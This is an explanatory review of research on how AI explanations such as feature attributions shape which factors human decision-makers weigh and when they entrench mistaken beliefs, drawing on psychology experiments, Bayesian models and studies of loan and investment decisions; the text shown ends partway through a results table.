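# How AI explanations shape which factors people weigh and when they entrench mistaken beliefs

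## What AI explanations show and how their effects on judgement are measured

An AI explanation is a set of reasons given with an AI system's output, such as a list of influential factors, a highlighted patch of an image, a similar past case, or a paragraph of text. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to advise decision-makers, and many of these systems now supply reasons because their models are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Much of the research in this field, known as explainable AI, examines whether explanations make people trust a system or follow its advice. A smaller body of work examines how explanations affect people's own judgement: which facts they consider, how heavily they weigh each one, and whether their mistaken beliefs grow weaker or stronger.

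*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) illustrates the problem with a loan officer whose AI system predicts how likely each applicant is to default. The system used to give her only an opaque prediction, an output without reasons, but now it also shows the factors behind each prediction. She is surprised that it relies strongly on how applicants charge their smartphones. She came to the job believing, for instance, that heavy debt is a bad sign and that phones are irrelevant. Such prior beliefs make up her mental model, her lasting picture of how an applicant's circumstances relate to repayment, which she uses with or without an AI. Her decisions also have factor weights. The weight of debt, for example, is how strongly her decisions vary with debt when everything else about the applicant stays the same.

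The explanation can affect her in three ways that are easy to confuse. She may follow the advice, meaning only that her decision matches the system's. Researchers call this overreliance when the advice is wrong. She may reweight the factors, so that charging habits now count in her decisions and debt perhaps counts for less. Or she may change her beliefs about the world and still think that charging habits reveal a bad borrower after the system is gone. Bauer and colleagues imagine her judging her daughter's new boyfriend by how he charges his phone. That would be a spillover, in which a belief from one task alters a decision in another. If she already believes, wrongly, that self-employed people are poor risks, and believes it at least as firmly after seeing the system's reasons, the belief has become entrenched.

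Lenders have a legal motive to show staff such reasons, because staff may have to pass them on to the applicant. The European Union's *Article 86*, part of the AI Act, entitles people to an explanation from an organisation that bases a seriously adverse decision about them on a listed high-risk system. The article applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that classify those systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Its timetable does not mention Article 86, so the practical force of the right before December 2027 is uncertain. For loans, the European Union's *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, entitles applicants to a clear explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them by automated processing. The directive applies from 20 November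 2026, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026).

### Forms of explanation

Suppose the system gives an applicant a 21 per cent risk of default. A feature attribution lists his circumstances with a score for each: heavy debt, +10 percentage points; irregular phone charging, +4; nine years as a customer, −3. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result, for example "with a third less debt, his predicted risk would fall below the bank's limit". Usually several changes would have altered the result, and the system's designer chooses which one to display, so a factor missing from the counterfactual may still have mattered a great deal.

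An explanation can also show similar examples, such as past applicants whom the system places close to this one, along with how their loans turned out. The officer then has to work out what those applicants have in common. For images and documents, designers often highlight the regions that most influenced the output. A coloured patch on a chest X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but not what about that area mattered. Written rationales are the easiest form to read. They are also the hardest to check, because a language model can write a fluent account that does not match the computation behind the prediction.

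Feature attributions are the most widely used form of explanation in practice, according to Bauer and colleagues. Readers easily infer more from the scores than the calculation supports.

### How additive attribution works

An additive attribution splits a prediction into a starting point and a set of contributions:

prediction = average prediction + sum of factor scores

In symbols, *f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ, where *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for the case *x*, φ₀ is its average prediction and each φᵢ is the score of one factor. If the average applicant has a predicted risk of 10 per cent, the predicted risk in the case above is 10 + (10 + 4 − 3) = 21 per cent. Each score is therefore a comparison with the average applicant. A bank that averaged over approved borrowers only, rather than all applicants, would get different scores for the same man and the same prediction.

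SHAP and LIME, the two best-known methods, calculate the scores by feeding inputs to a model and recording its outputs.

SHAP comes from game theory and treats the factors as players in a team whose joint result is the prediction. If the nine years as a customer are left out, the expected prediction is 10 per cent with no information about the applicant, 18 with his debt alone, 12 with his charging habits alone and 24 with both. If debt is added first, it raises the prediction by 8 points and charging then raises it by 6. If charging is added first, it raises the prediction by 2 points and debt then raises it by 12. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives debt a score of 10 and charging a score of 4. The years as a customer lower the prediction by 3 points whatever else is known, so their score is −3. Adding the three scores to the initial 10 per cent again gives 21. With thirty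 factors there are more than a billion combinations, so the software estimates the averages instead of computing every combination.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, some with less debt, some with steadier charging, and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real applicant. The scores come from this formula, which approximates the model only for cases similar to this one. Bauer and colleagues note that the two methods can give slightly different scores for the same case, although a user unfamiliar with the mathematics would interpret them in much the same way.

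In the example, charging got a score of 4, although it added 2 points on its own and 6 points on top of debt. The officer cannot tell from the score how far the prediction would fall if the applicant charged his phone every night. A SHAP score of +500 for a balcony is likewise an average over combinations of the apartment's other features, but Bauer and colleagues explain it as $500 on the apartment's predicted price, and most readers will take it that way.

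People also use different displays in different ways. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they guessed an AI's output, such as a wine's quality grade, for cases with five attributes each. In sessions with signed scores, everyone came to add up the bars, or at least the largest ones. Other sessions used an unsigned "importance" display, which keeps only the scores that support the prediction and sets the rest to zero. For the loan applicant, it would show 10, 4 and nothing for his years as a customer. Students used this display in several ways. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the prominent attributes. Some used the examples they had seen to work out whether each attribute raised or lowered the output, and then added the scores. Some looked only for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the attribute values, a method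 that Bin Rawshan and colleagues call flawed because an attribute's importance depends on its value. Others became confused and ignored the explanation.

The researchers chose subjects that students would know little about. But a loan officer has many opinions about borrowers, and when a display omits the direction of an effect, she can infer it from what she already believes.

### The model's reasons and causes in the world

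A factor score describes the model. The +4 for phone charging means that this input raised the model's output for this applicant. It doesn't show whether people who charge their phones irregularly default more often, or whether their charging habits have anything to do with why they default.

In practice the officer can move from one conclusion to the next within seconds. She sees the +4 and correctly concludes that the system counts irregular charging against the man. Then she concludes that irregular chargers are bad risks. For that to follow, the model would have to be right about this factor, which a model that is accurate overall can still get wrong, and the score would have to apply to other applicants, whose circumstances differ. Finally, she decides that such people are careless and that careless people do not repay. Nothing in the display supports this. Irregular charging might instead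 be common among people who work night shifts, whose pay may be unstable.

Treating a factor that predicts an outcome as one that causes it can lead to worse decisions than having no information. For example, a bank might have always called its self-employed borrowers every month, so that few of them default. A model trained on the bank's records will give self-employment a negative score, meaning that it lowers the predicted risk of default. This is correct as a prediction, because those borrowers do repay under the bank's current practice. But an officer who concludes that self-employed people are safe borrowers and stops the calls will remove what kept their defaults low.

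Users can also learn something true from an explanation because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, a model may have picked up real regularities that no one in the bank had noticed. Whether a change of belief after an explanation is good or bad therefore depends on whether the earlier belief was right and whether the explanation agrees with it.

### Right and wrong beliefs, confirming and conflicting explanations

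A loan officer might believe that self-employment raises the risk of default. This belief about a single factor can be true or false, and an AI explanation can confirm it or conflict with it.

| Her prior belief | The explanation | What good judgement would do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Confirms it | Become somewhat more confident, provided that the system has evidence she lacks |
| Right | Conflicts with it | Look for the source of the conflict; keep the belief if her own evidence is stronger than the system's record |
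| Wrong | Confirms it | Gain no more confidence than the system's record warrants, and keep checking against actual repayments |
| Wrong | Conflicts with it | Move towards the explanation, as far as the system's record on this factor justifies |

People can tell whether an explanation agrees with them without knowing whether they were right to begin with. Even someone who reasons well will therefore sometimes become surer of a mistaken belief when an explanation confirms it, so a strengthened mistaken belief is not enough to show bias. People show confirmation bias if they become much more confident when an explanation confirms their view, but barely less confident when an equally reliable one conflicts with it. Their errors will then tend to persist even when the system is correct.

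The model's agreement with the officer is sometimes no evidence that she is right. If the developers trained the model on past decisions by the bank's own officers, and those officers distrusted the self-employed, its predictions will reflect that distrust. The officer may then mistake her colleagues' opinion for independent support.

### Four measurements and what they miss

The simplest measure is how often people agree with the AI. Suppose the officer agrees with the system on 85 of 100 applicants. If she would have decided 80 of those the same way alone, the advice changed only five of her decisions. The agreement rate doesn't separate those five from the other 80, or good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies that do separate good advice from bad, counting acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejection of correct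 advice as under-reliance. The review kept 22 studies from 729 search results and excluded several that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switches of decision. In 20 of the 22, participants went through a sequence of steps, which lets a researcher record an answer both before and after the advice. This is much better than measuring agreement alone, but it still doesn't show the reasons behind the final answer. An officer who switches from approval to refusal might have done so because of the applicant's debt, because of his phone, or because she assumes the computer is right.

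Factor weights go a step further. The researcher collects the officer's risk estimates for many applicants and fits a regression:

estimate = *a* + *b*₁ × debt + *b*₂ × charging + *b*₃ × years as customer + error

Each *b* is the weight of one factor, and the researcher compares the weights with and without explanations. A change in *a* would mean that the decision-maker has become more severe or more lenient with everyone. In yes-or-no decisions, it can reflect a new evidence threshold, the amount of evidence she requires before saying yes. The method needs many decisions and factors that vary independently. If indebted applicants are nearly always irregular chargers as well, regression cannot separate the effects of the two factors.

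Following advice can also look like reweighting. Suppose the officer ignores charging, the model adds 4 points for irregular charging, and her final estimate in each case is the midpoint between her own estimate and the model's. Her final estimates will then be 2 points higher for irregular chargers, and the regression will give charging a weight of 2, even if she has no idea that the model uses it. The choice of comparison group therefore matters. Bauer and colleagues gave some participants no AI support, some an opaque prediction and some a prediction with an explanation. Participants in the last two groups could all copy the model's output, so a difference in weights between those groups points to the explanation.

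Researchers find out what people believe by asking them. Before and after using the system, the officer states how much she thinks irregular charging raises the risk of default. This is the most direct evidence of entrenchment, but the first question may make her notice a factor she would otherwise have overlooked. People's answers also vary slightly from one occasion to the next, so the study needs a group that answers twice without seeing any explanation. And her second answer may describe the model rather than her own belief, because she assumes that is what the researcher wants. Bin Rawshan and colleagues test knowledge of the model deliberately, by asking participants to predict the AI's output. A person could do very well on that test while believing that the AI is wrong about the world, so a study of mistaken beliefs has to ask about actual borrowers.

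The remaining measure is attention, which researchers record with eye trackers, reading times or clicks. These data are collected while the officer decides and do not depend on what she is willing or able to say about herself. They can show that she stopped reading the applicant's file once the scores appeared, or that salience guided her attention to the longest bar, whatever it stood for. However, they cannot establish how much weight she gave each factor. She may stare at the phone-charging score because she finds it convincing or absurd, and an experienced officer may need only a glance at the debt figure that determines her decision.

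Accuracy, the usual measure of whether an AI system helps, can stay the same even when explanations change which factors people weigh. Suppose an officer assessing 100 applicants refuses everyone with high debt before she sees the explanations, and everyone who charges irregularly afterwards. Her accuracy doesn't change if both rules lead to the same number of correct decisions.

| Group | Applicants | Would default | Right decisions, debt rule | Right decisions, charging rule |
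|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, irregular charging | 30 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| High debt, regular charging | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Low debt, irregular charging | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Low debt, regular charging | 50 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 82 | 82 |

She is right 82 times under either rule, but she has gone from relying entirely on debt to ignoring it, and 20 people receive the opposite decision. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

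Explanations can change the officer's beliefs without changing her decisions. Suppose she accepts the system's recommendation in every case, with or without an explanation. Her agreement with the system, her accuracy and her estimated weights are then the same in both conditions. If the explanations have persuaded her that charging habits reveal character, the researcher can find this out only by asking her or by having her judge new applicants without the system.

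## The psychology and formal models of learning from explanations

Psychologists studied how people learn from explanations long before AI systems began giving them. Their experiments suggest several ways an explanation could change how much weight a person gives a factor, or strengthen a mistaken belief. Economists and psychologists have also built mathematical models of how beliefs change, which help determine whether a person who resists an explanation is biased or has good reason to doubt it.

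### Salience and the search for causes

People tend to assign too much causal influence to whatever stands out, which psychologists call causal overattribution. In *Point of View and Perceptions of Causality*, Taylor and Fiske (1975) seated observers around two people having a conversation. Some observers faced one speaker, some faced the other, and some could see both equally well. They all heard the same words, but those who faced one speaker thought that speaker had done more to direct the conversation. Those who could see both divided the credit about evenly.

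A display of factor scores also directs the loan officer's attention. The model may use dozens of factors while her screen lists six. If salience works here as it did in the conversation, she will overestimate how much those six matter to repayment and pay less attention to the rest of the file. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, a study of job counsellors, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) argue that a factor stands out most when its score contradicts what the user believes. A single surprising score could then distract her from other useful information.

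Thinking harder about what caused an event may not reduce the effect of salience, and may make people use evidence less. Smith and Miller (1979), in *Salience and the Cognitive Mediation of Attribution*, asked 84 students what had caused events such as "The turnips at dinner disgust Penny". Each event came with evidence, such as whether the turnips disgusted other people too. The researchers made either the person or the object salient by naming it first. Some students only marked two rating scales, while others first wrote down several possible causes, up to five, and considered them all. Word order affected both groups equally, but considering several causes reduced the influence of the evidence from about 8.3 points to 4.6 on a scale running from object to person. In a second study, a delay before answering increased the effect of salience.

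Across the first study, though, word order moved judgements by only 0.7 points, while the evidence moved them by 6.8. Salience is probably more dangerous when the officer knows little about a factor than when her file contains many relevant facts.

Researchers disagree about where the effect arises. The experiments in *Illusory causation* (2002) support the view that people register salient information differently from the start. *Structural models for the mediation of salience effects on attribution* (1982) points to attention and people's existing knowledge. If the difference arises when people first see the information, a warning shown after the scores will come too late to prevent it.

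### Judging and seeking evidence

Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's existing opinion, so unlike salience, it can't affect someone who has no opinion about a factor. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The researchers swapped the methods of the two studies for half the students, so the quality of the methods could not explain a preference. Students still found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. At the end, both sides said that their views had become more extreme.

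That last finding is the weakest, because it relies on students' own reports of how much their attitudes had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found little polarisation when they compared attitudes before and after. The evidence that people criticise unwelcome findings more harshly is stronger than the evidence that mixed findings drive them further apart.

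An officer who distrusts the self-employed might therefore accept a score of +6 for self-employment immediately, but respond to a score of −6 by asking how many self-employed borrowers were in the developers' data. The question is reasonable, but she shows bias by asking it only about the score that contradicts her belief. A more detailed explanation might make this bias worse by giving her more to object to.

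People can also miss their errors without being attached to a belief. In a puzzle that Wason introduced in 1960, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and they propose other triples to discover it. The rule is any three increasing numbers, but many participants guess that the numbers must rise by two. They try triples such as 8, 10, 12, hear "yes" each time, and announce the wrong rule. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this a positive test strategy, meaning that people check cases where they expect a "yes". They argued that the strategy is often sensible, because such a test can also return a "no" and is efficient when the thing sought is rare, but it fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule.

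An officer might guess that the system penalises irregular phone charging among the self-employed. She opens the files of self-employed applicants who charge irregularly and finds a positive score in each. If the model adds those points for salaried applicants too, she will never discover this from those files, however open-minded she is. She needs to see the scores of salaried applicants, which she has no reason to look up.

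### What explaining does to a belief

People who have worked out why a belief should be true can keep believing it after the evidence for it is discredited. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave participants case histories of two firefighters. The cases suggested to some participants that people who like risk make better firefighters, and to others that they make worse ones. The researchers asked some participants to explain the connection in writing, then told participants that the cases were invented. Many still believed in the connection, and those who had written an explanation held on to it more strongly.

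Suppose the bank discovers that its system's scores for phone charging came from a data error, and withdraws them. By then the officer may have decided that people who charge their phones irregularly are careless, and the correction leaves that belief unchanged. However, the participants in the experiment wrote their own explanations, whereas the officer reads someone else's. A bare list of scores may be closer to the experiment than a full written rationale, because she has to supply the reason herself.

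Imagining that something is true can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked people to imagine either that Ford had won or that Carter had won, and they became more likely to expect the result they had imagined. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed such experiments and proposed that people who explain a hypothesis temporarily treat it as true, interpret the evidence in that light, and do not fully return to a neutral position. Considering a rival hypothesis reduces the effect. A rationale that only gives reasons why an applicant will default could therefore make the officer more confident of a default, even if she already knew those reasons.

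Explaining can also make people less confident. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. Most ratings were high, but they fell after people tried to write out step by step how a device worked, and fell again after a test question such as how to pick the lock. They called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Whether explaining lowers confidence depends on the task. People who try to explain *how* a lock works soon reach parts they cannot describe, but they can usually produce a story about *why* risk-takers make good firefighters.

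AI explanations usually demand no such effort from the reader, so a user may feel that she understands a system when she does not. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found this illusion of understanding among people who used explanations of loan-default predictions. Warren and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of explanation for a system that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. People were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations ("he would have been under the limit if he had drunk less") than with causal ones, but both kinds improved their predictions of the system's output equally. An officer who feels that she understands the system has less reason to check whether it is right, which puts her judgement at risk even if her earlier beliefs were correct.

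### Keeping or rebuilding a mental model

Vandenbosch and Higgins (1996), in *Information Acquisition and Mental Models*, studied managers who used computer systems that supplied company information. They distinguished mental-model maintenance, in which new information fits and reinforces managers' existing beliefs, from mental-model building, in which managers change their beliefs to accommodate it. They also distinguished searching for the answer to a specific question from general browsing.

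A loan officer deciding on an application has a particular question to answer and may be under time pressure, so she might use an explanation to check her existing beliefs and rebuild them only if explanations keep contradicting them. Bauer and colleagues used this distinction between checking and rebuilding beliefs to interpret their experiments on investments and apartment prices. The distinction describes two possible results of learning but does not predict which will occur, so it is harder to disprove than the other accounts.

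### Which mechanisms researchers had tested with AI

None of the founding experiments used AI explanations. In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on cognitive biases in users of explainable AI. They selected 37 papers that revealed cognitive biases from an initial 285. They concluded that explanations reduce some biases and worsen others. They also concluded that biases influence how designers build explanations and can distort the user studies that evaluate them.

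According to Brand's summary of the review (2023), the map contains 53 biases. When a paper didn't name a bias, the reviewers identified one themselves using published lists and general knowledge. An entry may therefore be an interpretation of what users did, which the original study may never have tested against other interpretations.

Researchers had tested some mechanisms directly by 2022. Besides the work of Chromik and colleagues, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on early information. Users' first impressions of an AI system were key to how they saw it. Research on confirmation bias was only starting. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) predicted that people would feel more confident when the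 factors in an explanation matched their own idea of what causes the outcome. They tested this with job counsellors and described their study as the first of its kind. Evidence on positive testing and on beliefs that survive discrediting still came mainly from experiments without AI.

Later reviews do not fill the gap. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that few studies had directly examined how a specific human bias affects decisions made with AI, and cites a review by Boonprakong and colleagues that criticised researchers for not naming the bias they meant. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* synthesises the literature and adds a small experiment of its own, which it calls exploratory.

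### Bayes' rule and the weighted average

To call a response biased, a researcher needs a standard for how far the person's belief should have moved. Bayes' rule supplies one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose the officer is 80 per cent sure (odds of 4 to 1) that self-employment raises the risk of default, and knows that the system answers 80 per cent of such questions correctly. A confirming report is then four times as probable if she is right as if she is wrong, so it raises her odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. A conflicting report divides her odds by four, which leaves her at 50 per cent.

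An ideal reasoner who already leans towards a belief therefore loses more percentage points of confidence when evidence contradicts it than she gains when evidence supports it, in this case 30 against 14, because she has less room to become surer. A study that finds people shifting equally in both directions might have found a bias.

Often the officer's belief is about an amount. A common model then treats her new estimate as a weighted average:

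posterior = *a* × prior + (1 − *a*) × explanation

Here *a* is the weight she keeps on her own view. If she thinks self-employment adds 10 points to the risk, the display shows −2, and *a* is 0.7, her new estimate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4. After five such explanations, her estimate is close to zero. If *a* is 0.9, it is still about 5. Researchers can calculate *a* from a person's answers before and after an explanation, and confirmation bias would appear as a higher *a* for conflicting explanations than for confirming ones.

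The formula follows from Bayes' rule if her uncertainty about both numbers is normally distributed. In that case *a* depends on how precise her knowledge is compared with the explanation, so an expert should have a higher *a* than a novice. The formula also assumes that she treats the score as a measurement of the world, although it is not one.

A researcher who records only estimates will miss some forms of entrenchment. A display of exactly +10 leaves the officer's estimate unchanged but may make her much surer of it. When *a* lies between 0 and 1, her estimate cannot move away from the explanation. If she sees −2 and raises her estimate from 10 to 12, *a* is 1.17, which cannot be a share because it is greater than 1.

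### When people misread the evidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who reasons correctly from evidence she has partly misread. She is weighing two possibilities, for example that self-employment raises or lowers the risk of default. She receives reports, each of which points to the truth with probability θ, greater than one half. Once she leans one way, she misreads a conflicting report as a confirming one with probability *q*. She does not know she does this, and she updates by Bayes' rule on what she thinks she saw.

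If she leans the wrong way, reports will seem to confirm her view with probability (1 − θ) + *q*θ. The (1 − θ) comes from reports that really are mistaken, and the *q*θ from correct reports that she misreads. When this sum exceeds one half, more evidence tends to make her surer of her mistake. That happens when

*q* > 1 − 1/(2θ)

If 70 per cent of reports are correct, the threshold is about 29 per cent. Suppose she misreads 40 per cent of conflicting reports. Of every 100 reports, 30 support her mistaken belief and she misreads another 28 as supporting it. If many officers like her started out undecided, about 13 per cent would become practically certain of the wrong answer, however many reports they saw, and the rest would become practically certain of the right one.

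The result depends on her misreading the conflicting reports. If she merely ignored 40 per cent of them, she would count 30 reports for her mistaken view and 42 against it, and would eventually correct it. The form of the explanation could therefore matter a great deal. A bar marked −6 is hard to misread, but she could more easily read what she expects into an "importance" display without plus or minus signs or a paragraph full of qualifications.

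### When distrust is reasonable

In the calculations so far, the officer knew how reliable the system was. Usually she has to work that out as she goes, and she may reasonably use her own beliefs to do it, just as someone who sees a thermometer showing 40°C on a snowy day can conclude that it is probably broken.

Suppose again that she is 80 per cent sure of her belief. She gives a 70 per cent probability that the system is reliable, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, and a 30 per cent probability that it is only guessing. A reliable system would contradict her with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a guessing one with probability 0.5. After one conflicting report, the probability that the system is reliable is

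(0.7 × 0.26) / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.55

After a confirming report, the same calculation with 0.74 in place of 0.26 gives 0.78. Her trust should rise from 70 to 78 per cent in this case and fall from 70 to 55 per cent in the other, even though she has not checked any predictions against the facts.

Now the system reports on another factor, about which she has no opinion. The report should make her 72 per cent sure if the system contradicted her earlier and 81 per cent sure if it agreed, so she is reasoning correctly if she gives the same report more weight when the system has agreed with her.

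Even in this example, she should not dismiss the first conflicting report. It should lower her belief from 80 to 53 per cent, whereas a confirmation should raise it only to 93 per cent. Doubt about a source's reliability justifies giving its later reports less weight, but it does not explain why someone would gain a lot of confidence from one confirmation and lose almost none from one conflict.

In the model in *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality rate it more highly when it reports what they already thought likely, so even an honest newspaper has a reason to slant its reports towards their expectations. This incentive weakens when readers later find out what happened. A developer who selects explanations by how highly users rate them could face the same incentive. When the users are loan officers, later feedback might do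 little to weaken it, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) examined networks of connected beliefs and showed that the same evidence can move two perfect reasoners' beliefs in opposite directions if they hold different beliefs about another factor that affects what the evidence means. They applied this analysis to earlier studies of polarisation and ran their own experiment, in which people's beliefs tended to move in the directions the theory predicted.

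A third factor can also justify a small response to a first conflict. Suppose the officer knows that the bank makes monthly calls to its self-employed borrowers, which hide the risk of lending to them. She expects the system to give self-employment a negative score with probability 0.9 if it is harmless and 0.6 if it is risky. A negative score then multiplies her odds of 4 that self-employment is risky by 0.6/0.9, so her belief falls only from 80 to 73 per cent. A positive score would surprise her more and multiply her odds by 0.4/0.1, raising her belief to 94 per cent. Her belief should therefore rise twice as much after agreement as it falls after disagreement.

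Even reasonable distrust can preserve a mistaken belief. If a person's belief is wrong and the system happens to confirm it, she will trust the system more next time. A bank that wants fewer mistaken beliefs has to address both bias and reasonable distrust, which need different remedies. Someone who distrusts the system for good reasons needs evidence of its accuracy, but that evidence may do little for someone who misreads what the system shows.

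### How to tell bias from distrust

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a spoken symptom checker. The 81 participants received short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation with brief reasons and answered again. The recommendation agreed with them half of the time. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on average, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. The researchers see this as confirmation bias, because someone equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence from disagreement as they gained from agreement.

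But when people can switch, their confidence after the AI disagrees may be in a new diagnosis, and participants switched in 45.7 per cent of those cases. Switching can produce the same lopsided pattern even when nobody is biased. Suppose two ideal reasoners treat the AI as right 78 per cent of the time, with its errors divided evenly between the other two diagnoses. Anna is 50 per cent sure of her choice and Ben is 80 per cent sure of his, and each considers the two alternatives equally likely. If the AI agrees with them, their confidence rises to 88 and 97 per cent, an average gain of 27 points. If it disagrees, Anna switches and is 70 per cent sure of her new diagnosis, while Ben keeps his and falls to 50 per cent, an average loss of 5 points.

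Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did look separately at the cases in which people kept their diagnosis. In those cases, confidence fell by 0.36 points after a disagreement, still much less than it rose after an agreement. This is better evidence of bias, since Ben lost 30 points. Even so, people who trust the AI are likely to switch when it contradicts them, so those who keep their diagnosis will more often distrust it and have little reason to lose confidence. The researchers argue that differences between people cannot explain the result, because every participant received both kinds of recommendation. But trusting and distrustful people can still account for different shares of the cases in which someone kept their diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate participants by their trust in the AI.

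In a stronger test, researchers would tell participants how accurate the system is, show them its record on similar questions, and check that they believe this information. Uncertainty about the source would then have little effect on their responses. If they still revised their beliefs less after conflicts than Bayes' rule requires, bias would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would also have to ask about known flaws in the data, such as the bank's phone calls.

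Experiments could also test whether trust in the system carries over from one topic to another. An officer who has come to doubt the system should discount its reports on all similar factors, including those where she has no opinion and those where its reports support her view. If she dismisses its report on self-employment but relies fully on its report on debt when it supports her view, doubt about the system's general quality does not explain her behaviour.

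Repeated conflict provides another test. If the officer in the earlier example receives several conflicting reports, each with its own independent chance of error, her beliefs should develop as follows:

| Conflicting reports | Confidence in her belief | Trust that the system is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 1 | 53% | 55% |
| 2 | 34% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |

Her trust falls at first and then recovers, because a system that was guessing would be unlikely to repeat the same answer. An officer with the bias Rabin and Schrag describe might instead grow surer of her belief. However, twenty explanations from one model are not independent, since the model may repeat a single error each time. A researcher would need separate models or datasets to run this test properly.

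The simplest check is to ask people what the explanation showed. An officer who recalls a score of −6 as +6 has misread or misremembered it, which distrust of the system cannot explain.

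## Experiments that measure beliefs before and after explanations

The two experiments by Bauer and colleagues are the most detailed on whether AI explanations change people's beliefs. In the first, laypeople decided whether to trust strangers with money, and the researchers inferred their beliefs from those decisions. In the second, property professionals stated their beliefs in euros. In both, participants made judgements on their own before and after a stage with AI advice, so if a change lasts into the final stage, they can't simply be copying what is on the screen.

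### Lending to strangers

The 607 participants in the first experiment played investors. In each round, an investor could keep 10 units of money or give them to a borrower. The borrower could then keep everything, leaving the investor with nothing, or make a repayment that left the investor with 20 units. Investing therefore paid off on average when the chance of repayment was above one half. The borrowers were 50 people from an earlier study who had already committed to repaying or keeping the money.

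Investors saw ten facts about each borrower: five standard personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), competitiveness, patience, gender, and whether the person had younger or older siblings. The researchers wanted traits that helped predict repayment but that people would have no strong opinions about.

Each investor first judged ten borrowers without help. They then judged 20 new borrowers with an AI system that stated whether each one would probably repay. 306 participants saw only this prediction. The other 301 also saw LIME scores as coloured bars, green for evidence of repayment and red for evidence against it, with longer bars for stronger evidence. Finally, everyone judged the first ten borrowers again without the system, and the researchers did not mention that these were the same people. Participants did not learn how their investments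 had turned out until the end, so the AI system was their only source of new information about the borrowers' traits.

The researchers estimated how strongly each trait influenced the decision to invest, and compared the two groups:

effect of explanations = change in weight with explanations − change in weight with opaque predictions

The subtraction removes the effects of practice and of seeing predictions if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. At the start, their weights did not differ significantly. But gender, conscientiousness, neuroticism and younger siblings had a significant influence in only one of the groups, so Bauer and colleagues did not interpret the results for those four. Their warning that explanations could strengthen recruiters' prejudice against women is therefore an extrapolation from other traits, although they had reported in a working paper two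 years earlier that explanations increased the weight of gender.

Predictions without explanations made people rely less on the traits while the system was available. Explanations moved the weights people gave the traits towards the LIME scores. These scores were usually largest for competitiveness, which counted against repayment, and patience, which counted in favour. Explanations raised the weight people gave competitiveness by 240 per cent and the weight they gave patience by 95 per cent. The figure for competitiveness is so large partly because people initially gave this trait little weight. In the working paper, the effect was 7.9 percentage points in the chance of investing for each standard deviation of competitiveness. Agreeableness had mattered most to people at first but hardly affected the AI's predictions, and explanations lowered its weight by 45 per cent.

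Once the system was gone, people who had seen predictions without explanations weighed the traits much as they had at the start. Those who had seen explanations still gave more weight to competitiveness (up 149 per cent) and patience (up 59 per cent), but their weight for agreeableness returned to about its original level.

Bauer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of confirmation bias. Participants already thought that competitive people were less likely to repay and patient people more likely, and they held on to explanations that matched these beliefs. They discounted agreeableness only while the display indicated that they should.

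Salience could produce the same pattern, because the two traits with lasting changes also had the longest bars, and a short bar like the one beside "agreeableness" is easy to forget. The interpretation also depends heavily on agreeableness, which varied little among the borrowers. According to the online appendix by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 88 per cent of them scored high or very high on it and none scored very low, so it is hard to measure how people responded to differences in it. People did give less weight afterwards to openness, which the display also marked as unimportant. The researchers suggest that people were concentrating on a few traits and neglecting the rest, but people may also have been willing to give up a belief that they did not hold strongly.

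### Overruling correct predictions

The explanations made people's decisions worse. The table shows how often investors made the choice that earned them more money.

| Stage | Opaque predictions | Predictions with explanations |
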